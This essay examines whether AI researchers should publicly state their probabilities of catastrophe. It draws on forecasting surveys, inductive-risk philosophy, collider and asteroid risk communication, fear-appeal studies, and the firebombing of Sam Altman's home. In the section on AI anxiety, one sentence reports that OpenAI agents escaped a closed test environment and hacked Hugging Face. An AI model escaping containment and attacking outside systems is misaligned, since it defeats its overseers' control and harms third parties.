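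Emphasis can also make a researcher seem more worried than she is. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had been thinking about the comparison and should have focused on the word "extinction". Anyone who took his signature as a prediction of extinction misunderstood him. A researcher who mainly fears fraud would similarly mislead the legislator if she spent her half hour on extinction because it gets more attention.

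A researcher may give a colleague far more detail than she gives a legislator, as long as neither would feel deceived if they overheard the other conversation. If she tells the legislator that a bill will solve the problem and tells the colleague that it will barely help, she is deceiving one of them.

The researcher might also wait until after the vote to publish her 10% estimate. The epidemiologist delayed her warning for two days to let hospitals prepare, and people could still act on it afterwards. The legislator cannot use an estimate published after he votes, so this delay is much harder to defend unless the researcher has already published her views somewhere he or his staff can find them.

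## Whether a personal probability of catastrophe is worth stating

The researcher who meets the legislator may keep her 10% to herself for the simpler reason that she doubts the number means anything. Researchers have no record of other civilisations building advanced AI, so they can't calculate how often it leads to catastrophe. If her estimate is a hunch, she could argue that leaving it out hides no knowledge, just as a doctor hides nothing by declining to guess at a diagnosis before the test results arrive.

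### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar cases, as insurers do to price car insurance. She can also calculate from a theory she trusts, or use her own judgement and point to her record.

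Asteroid researchers can extrapolate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in estimating how likely we are to lose control of a superintelligence. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low estimate of the risk, but only for today's AI, not for the systems people are worried about.

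A good forecasting record doesn't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who reports it and one who never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who assigns a 1% probability to one-in-a-million dangers can therefore look like an excellent forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are biased upward, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and then spend their time with others who agree.

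Many warnings are also vague about what will happen. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried that people would repeat this as a date. A forecast of extinction by 2030 has to account for whether dangerous systems exist by then, whether someone deploys them, whether the safeguards fail, and whether the result is everyone's death rather than, for example, a very large cyberattack. Saying "could" commits a speaker to almost no view on these steps, since even something with a one-in-a-million chance could happen.

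These are good reasons to give such figures little weight, but a researcher who keeps quiet can still be hiding something, because she knows what she believes even if nobody knows the real odds. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these forecasts. They ask forecasters to explain how they reached their figures, not to stop publishing them.

A person can also be worried without having a number, as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was when he answered Coxon. If he had said only that nobody can calculate the odds, his listeners would not have learned that he was worried. A researcher who has never formed an estimate has none to withhold, but she can still mislead people about how worried she is.

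### Why people need an estimate anyway

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven crew members, after cold weather made elastic seals in its booster rockets fail. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry thought the risk was about one in 100.

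Nobody had run large statistical trials of shuttle launches, but NASA still had to launch or wait, and either choice depended on some view of the danger. When engineers keep rough estimates to themselves because they lack better data, managers have only their own estimates to go on.

If no expert will state a probability of extinction by AI, a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it will probably spend what it would if the risk were close to zero. One researcher's silence rarely has this effect when hundreds of others are giving estimates. Silence matters most when everyone in a field refuses to guess, or when the public has heard of only one person who works in it.

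A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident, as they were, that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They reply in effect that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates first. Price puts the burden on the other side, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. Governments have to choose between these principles when they write laws, but a researcher can state her estimate without choosing, because stating it restricts nobody.

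### How far informed people disagree

The newest forecasts depend heavily on what people think AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 5% and 10% if it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same experts should give extinction a lower figure, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

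In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised).

AI researchers have tended to give higher figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and about half answered a question on whether AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was therefore high but not unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*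 (2026) reports the answers to almost the same question from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The mean was 50.5% before the event started, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But such lists often mix estimates of different events. This one puts Paul Christiano at 46% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, although Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover alone was also 10% to 20%.

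The word "catastrophic" is just as ambiguous. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* explains that losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey used the term "major harm event" for damage on that scale, and the median expert gave one a 62% chance by 2050.

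Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and this accounts for some of the disagreement. Better information might therefore reduce it. But learning about safety may make people worried, and people who are already worried are also more likely to learn about it, so it isn't clear which causes which.

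In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records spent months trying to persuade one another in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that few people changed their minds, and that many disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

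One person's figure should therefore change a listener's view only a little. Researchers whose figures differ may still agree about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both favour that.

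### Whether the cost of being wrong matters

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that there would be no runaway chain reaction before they set off the first atomic bomb. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

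Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. A doctor vaccinating a child needs more assurance that the vaccine is safe than a vet vaccinating a monkey, so a scientist who simply calls it safe cannot serve them both. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who says the probability is 5% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports 5%.

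Heather Douglas later added that scientists make risky judgements long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rats' livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate the danger, and calling them healthy made it more likely that a poison would go unnoticed. Price quotes Douglas as saying that "we want to hold scientists to the same standards as everyone else", which includes thinking about the consequences of their errors. She compares an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

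On Rudner's view, a researcher who tells the public that a technology is safe has decided how much evidence is enough when people's lives are at stake. She needs much stronger evidence to call a technology safe than to say that a danger deserves investigation. Price criticized the journal *Nature* on these grounds for an assessment it made in 2023, when it dismissed talk of extinction by AI as fearmongering. He thought its editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

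Jeffrey's view gives the researcher a reason to state her number, because officials and citizens can then decide how much risk to accept. His view counts equally against calling a 5% risk "unacceptable" and calling it "safe". If Douglas is right, though, the number already contains some of the researcher's values, so she should also say how she handled the doubtful evidence. Intemann made a similar demand of scientists who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger.

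None of these arguments justifies a researcher softening her estimate because people may react badly to it. Inductive risk concerns the harm that follows if she is wrong, but people can panic even if she is right, so the prospect of panic has no bearing on whether the evidence supports 5% or 1%. It may be a reason to delay a statement or word it carefully, but if she lowers the figure to prevent panic, she is no longer giving her honest assessment.

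### When the safety argument might be wrong

Researchers sometimes give tiny probabilities of disaster, such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why listeners should not take such figures at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only part of the overall probability that the argument can supply. The overall probability also depends on how likely the argument is to contain a mistake, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it did.

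Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

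Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if readers examined every paper as closely as those in the top journals. American physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

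One objection is that a mistake could mean the true risk is lower than the estimate instead of higher. It could, but a risk of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that Ord and colleagues may be mistaken themselves. They reply that even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the total risk is still about one in ten million, or a hundred times the original figure.

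The formula also applies to people who predict doom. Suppose a researcher's argument implies a 99.9% chance of extinction but has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and she would put the risk at 20% if it were. Her estimate should be about 92%. For middling figures, a small chance of error makes little difference, but a large one still matters. If an argument implies a 10% risk but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the estimate should be 5.5%.

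### The collider and the word "zero"

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, gives its main answer in *Safety of the LHC*. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have already caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million such experiments without destroying the planet.

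That argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision could stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by pointing to dense stars that would have trapped such black holes and still exist. The law professor Eric Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that they ended up relying on eight white dwarfs. An earlier American collider had run for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety case. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After the correction, the risk was still very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

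Ord and colleagues did not think the Large Hadron Collider's safety report should be the final word. To illustrate, they assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the report was seriously flawed. To stay within that limit, the probability of disaster if there were a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for being so confident. But a mistake in a calculation about white dwarfs does not make dangerous black holes any easier to create, so the true probability may be far below 0.15%. Nobody can calculate it, so even in particle physics an estimate of the total risk depends partly on personal judgement.

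Critics have often repeated that CERN told its staff to call the risk zero. The claim comes from a conversation Elizabeth Kolbert described in *Crash Course* (*The New Yorker*, 14 May 2007). Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, put a pen in front of her and explained that quantum mechanics gives it a tiny chance of falling through the table. He said this never happens, but that the public understands "very small" and "not zero" differently from physicists. He then told her that CERN officials were now under instructions to say "that the probability is zero". Engelen was well placed to know, because his job included dealing with letters about the end of the world. But Kolbert cites no written instruction, and she doesn't report who gave the instructions or how strictly anyone followed them.

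Johnson found firmer evidence in CERN's published documents. The claim of safety grew stronger with each restatement, although the evidence for it did not. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, which relied on their work, wrote of "no conceivable danger". The committee that reviewed the group's report then described it as "excluding any possibility" of danger.

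Engelen had reason to worry about how people would interpret an honest answer. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek raised the possibility that a collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. He called this "not plausible", but a London newspaper still ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". Physics World also argued that a non-zero probability from theorists isn't in itself evidence of a threat.

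Saying "zero" can be an honest way of rounding. Nobody lies by saying that there is no chance of a pen falling through a table. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If he had no doubts about the argument for that figure, he could have called it zero without misleading anyone. But a physicist who allows for mistakes and arrives at one in a million cannot honestly say "zero", because that risk is too large to round down when everyone's life is at stake. An instruction to say "zero" also makes the word useless as evidence, since staff would say it whatever they believed.

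Physicists could have given better answers. Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", a remark that jdrouin (2008) reposted in *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator*. He admitted that the chance was not zero and made clear how little it worried him. A physicist with some doubt about the safety argument could say that she knows of no way the collider could destroy the Earth, that several independent arguments suggest it can't, and that the remaining risk is a mistake that everyone has missed.

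### What an honest estimate should include

A researcher who states a probability of catastrophe should first say which event she means, because people have used the word for extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and a $100 billion loss. She should give a date, since 5% by 2030 is far more alarming than 5% by 2100. She should also say what she assumes people will do in the meantime, because a warning may change the odds if they act on it.

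A researcher who gives a range shows listeners how firmly she holds her estimate. "About 5%, but I could easily be persuaded of anything from 1% to 15%" is more informative than "5%", and much more honest than "5.3%". Her reasons matter more than the range, because other people can check them. Davila Montenegro wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds, and editors to say whether a number is a personal judgement or comes from a specified model.

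Researchers often forget to say whether they have already adjusted their estimates toward other people's. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning suggests 20%, but she lowers her estimate to 8% because colleagues she respects say 2%. She could honestly report either figure, but only the 8% takes her colleagues' views into account. If ten researchers have all adjusted to one another, a journalist who averages their estimates will count the same opinions several times. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that forecasters may anchor on the published results of earlier surveys, so that their estimates converge without any new evidence. A researcher can avoid adding to this problem by giving both numbers.

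Even in a short television answer, a researcher can name the event and the date and say that the number is her own judgement. It helps to put these in the same sentence as the number. Wilczek called his scenario implausible, but the headline writer kept the scenario and left out his opinion of it. A sentence such as "I'd guess there's a one-in-twenty chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" is harder to quote only in part.

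## Whether frank warnings cause distress, resignation or violence

A warning can frighten people even when it names the event, gives a date and a range, and is fully understood. Critics of frank warnings predict that listeners will panic, that they will despair and give up, or that one of them will hurt somebody. The evidence is much stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

### Panic

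Desmond worried that announcing a fire at a crowded concert might start a stampede. In 1977 a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a Kentucky nightclub, during a comedy act in a packed room. Walter Bailey, an 18-year-old busboy, walked onto the stage, told the audience there was a fire, pointed out the exits and asked everyone to leave calmly. Most people left, but some stayed seated. Smoke reached the room within minutes, and most of the 165 people who died were in or near it. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements and found that people had mostly kept order and helped one another until the last moments. An earlier announcement would probably have saved many of those who died.

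Sociologists who study disasters have come to expect little panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, looked for cases of panic as a young researcher and found few. He defined panic as flight in which people stop thinking about anyone else, and thought it happened mainly when people saw their only way out closing and expected no help. Officials have often predicted far worse. In 1938 a group of British psychiatrists told their government to expect three to four million psychiatric casualties in the first six months of bombing. When the bombing came, there were far fewer patients than they had predicted.

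In 2008 the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess wrote about "elite panic", in which officials fear that the public will panic and may do harm by acting on that fear or by panicking themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, the mayor ordered police to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. Many of the most lurid reports of crime in the city turned out to be false.

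Quarantelli's definition of panic is narrow, however, and people can do damage without panicking. In 1979, two days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to only a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. They left in an orderly way and had some reason to go, because officials had been contradicting one another for two days. An epidemiologist who fears that people will crowd into hospitals is worried about this kind of reaction, and the research on panic doesn't show that she is wrong.

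Her fear applies less well to someone who says the chance of extinction within thirty years is 5%. People who heard this would have nowhere to run and no hospital to crowd into, so a stampede is one of the least likely results.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers published the odds as they changed. Borzych (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, that the odds passed 1% in late January. That put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. Only one other asteroid had reached that level in 25 years.

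NASA's estimate of the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on February 18. *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (NASA, 2025) describes this as the highest figure the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*). New observations halved NASA's figure within a day, and on February 24 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) announced that the odds had fallen to 0.004%. The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) ruled that out in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*.

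Journalists kept asking why the odds of an impact changed. At first, astronomers could say only that in 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that included the Earth. Each new observation shortened the strip. As long as the Earth was still on it, the Earth took up a larger share of it, so the odds rose. They fell sharply once the strip no longer included the Earth. In January, Paul Chodas of NASA thought the odds might reach 4% or 5% before, he hoped, dropping to zero. Someone who heard only that the odds had gone from 1% to 2% to 3% could easily have thought that the asteroid was closing in.

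ESA advised its European partners to give the facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA declined to publish a map of the places the asteroid might hit, because a map of the Earth doesn't show the space where the asteroid could pass harmlessly. An amateur then posted a fairly accurate map. A newspaper redrew it and wrongly included several more countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

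Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success" because the agencies had been open and accurate, and because most news reports were not sensational. This was NASA's assessment of its own work, and it was based on press coverage, not on how people felt. But Carson Fuls, who directs a survey that searches the sky for asteroids, told the Arizona Daily Star that the coverage had caused real fear, and that "it's hard to un-scare people". Neither man had measured the fear. Nobody fled, but nobody had reason to, since the possible impact was almost eight years away.

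The astronomers were also less candid than they seemed. Patrick Michel, who leads a European mission that studies how to deflect asteroids, said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that deflecting this one in time was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He added that astronomers hadn't really told the public this, because they were pretty sure the risk would go away. The case is good evidence that experts can publish a small, frightening probability without causing disorder, but it doesn't show how people would react if experts also told them there might be no way to prevent the disaster.

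### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have spent decades testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act on it. In a typical experiment, one group reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus, another reads a mild one or none, and researchers then check who wants the vaccine. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who got the frightening message scored higher on these measures than the average person who didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

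Messages had an effect of about 0.43 when they told people that the recommended action would help or that they were able to take it, and about half that when they did not. Messages that stressed only how terrible the danger was, as most warnings of extinction do, changed people's attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behavior was uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42).

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria, counting only experiments that varied both the threat and the promise of a solution and that measured behaviour, not just intentions. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only if people also had a solution they believed in (*d* = 0.31). Six experiments are very few, but it is reasonable to give behaviour extra weight because people often don't do what they intend to.

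A warning apparently has to offer an effective solution. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages worked better if they said that the recommended action would reduce the danger. Telling people that they were capable of taking it made no detectable difference. In a smaller set of experiments, with 2,166 people, everyone received a frightening message, but only some were also told about an effective response. Those who were told were much more likely to act or intend to act (*d* = 0.79).

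About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, which is a poor model for extinction. A vaccine protects someone who fears tetanus, but if someone who fears that AI will kill everyone writes to a legislator, it will make almost no difference unless many others do the same. The closest match in their data is environmental problems, where one person's efforts also count for little. Across 11 comparisons and 2,228 people, frightening messages about the environment had an effect of only 0.06.

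In the 71 samples from these studies where researchers measured fear, the frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones and found no benefit from the extra fear (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The estimate is imprecise because only 21 samples allowed the comparison. If it is about right, a researcher who describes in detail how everyone might die upsets people more than necessary, with no benefit. That is a reason for her to state her estimate of the risk plainly rather than withhold it.

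### The complaint that Coxon offered no remedy

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) wrote that a friend who covers arts and culture had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini thought everyone should be asking this question, and that Coxon hadn't answered it. He proposed no law, named no project that someone could shut down, and gave no documents or examples to support his account of the companies. She concluded that he was more likely to create anxiety than change.

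She asks for both evidence and a remedy. Evidence would help people decide whether to believe Coxon, and a former employee who has it should share it if they lawfully can. Research on fear appeals suggests she is right that a remedy is important, since it would help people who believed him to act. When Rowland warned about the ozone layer, people who believed him could stop buying spray cans, and many Americans did so before the government banned the gases in them.

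But a researcher may not know of a remedy that works. Hubinger said that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Someone who believes that cannot honestly offer a comforting solution with her warning, even though it would make the warning more effective. She can still warn people without one, just as a hotel guest who smells smoke can wake the others without knowing how to put out the fire.

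Even so, the researcher can usually say something useful. If she thinks a treaty, a safety test or more money for research would lower the risk, she can say so and explain how much she expects it to help. If she has no idea what would help, she can say who is working on the problem and which decisions are still open. As long as what she says is true, it gives a frightened reader somewhere to start.

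### Whether dire forecasts make people give up

Climate scientists have worried about fatalism for longer than AI researchers have. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after reading the terrible ending. A follow-up with 45 people found something similar. Those who became more sceptical seem to have rejected the news because they found it unbearable, which is different from giving up. Both samples were small, so the result needs confirmation.

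In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a far larger experiment, which tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Giving people gloomy facts about its effects raised the proportion willing to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other method. The researchers also offered to plant real trees for anyone who did a tedious task of picking out numbers. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of this work, and the gloomy facts led them to do less.

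If warnings about AI have a similar effect, a post could reach an enormous audience and leave very few people willing to do anything about it that takes effort. Coxon's 150 million views would then be a poor measure of his influence. But participants in the experiment read the gloomy facts in a few minutes and did the task straight afterwards. Someone who shares a frightening post may reach a reader who then works on the problem for years, and an experiment this short could not detect that.

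Another argument against talk of extinction is that it will make people care less about present harms. Lennard made this complaint about warnings from technology executives, and the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

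The headlines about existential threats strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people care less about present harms. In one experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, those who read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

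This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence against Lennard's argument, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a hearing about extinction may well replace one about data centres. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, and the published results do not cover whether the headlines left anyone distressed or resigned.

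Some campaigners think talk of extinction fails to move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, do more to raise concern about AI. They drew on public opinion research and a test of messages on 1,063 people. The research team included people from advocacy organisations and a campaign agency, who want to know which message mobilises the public. A researcher can take their advice about what to mention first. But if extinction worries her most, she will mislead her audience by talking only about jobs, even if that message raises more concern.

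### Anxiety about AI

By the autumn of 2026, some therapists were regularly hearing about AI, according to several accounts in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026). Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, including the fears of clients who did not work in technology. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the feeling "techistential dread".

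The distress is presumably real, but these accounts can't show that warnings from researchers caused it. Therapists see people who have sought help, and reporters look for therapists with something to say about AI. A client may fear losing his job, or worry about what a chatbot is doing to his daughter, without having read anything about extinction. Events may also have frightened people directly. Forlini attributes some of September's anxiety to news that AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

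Polls have the same weakness. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In those eight months, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the same statement on extinction as Schneier. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, and many read that it might take their jobs. The surveys can't separate the effects of these events. Two years later the share was 50%, although prominent people had kept issuing warnings.

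Measuring how much distress a warning causes would require giving it to a random half of a large group and following both halves for weeks. Until that is done, it is reasonable to assume that frank warnings upset some people, since research on fear appeals shows that frightening messages make people more afraid. It is also reasonable to assume that a few of those people suffer badly.

How much distress should count against speaking depends partly on whether the fear is appropriate. Someone who learns that his brakes are failing will be anxious, but nobody would say the mechanic harmed him by telling him. Fear that leads to a sensible decision is worth having. The question is harder for people who can do nothing with the information or were already close to despair. A researcher can't pick them out of an audience of millions, but she can avoid making things worse for them, and be more accurate,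 by leaving out the gruesome details, mentioning the chance that things will go well, and saying "5%" when she means 5%, not "we are all going to die".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Three days later federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with possession of an unregistered firearm and attempted destruction of property with explosives. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleged that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company, thrown the bomb, and then gone to the company's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Newsday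 (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney also charged him in state court with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

Police said the man accused of a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO had kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning" when they found him. Prosecutors said the document argued against AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that, according to the federal complaint, he had also written about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

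The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley quickly accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. If the complaint against the suspect is accurate, they had a point about his stated reasons, because he hadn't invented the idea that AI might cause extinction. But the accusation is much too broad if it covers everyone who has expressed that idea. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, as did the heads of rival companies. PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of the most powerful AI, requires its protesters to be peaceful.

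The attack shows that the danger is more than hypothetical, but one case can't establish how often warnings lead to violence, or whether this suspect would have attacked someone else for another reason if he had never heard of AI risk. A researcher with a large audience should assume that a very small number of listeners may be capable of something similar.

### Responsibility for what listeners do

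John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people should be free to write in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. The claim is the same, but outside the house the speaker can see what the crowd is about to do, and nobody has time to calm down or hear the other side.

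The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they are trying to bring about immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed. Coxon's statement that two companies were gambling with people's lives advocates nothing illegal, and Hubinger's estimate is even further from incitement. "Your Last Warning", as prosecutors describe it, is much closer to incitement, although a court would also have to decide whether its readers were likely to act on it at once.

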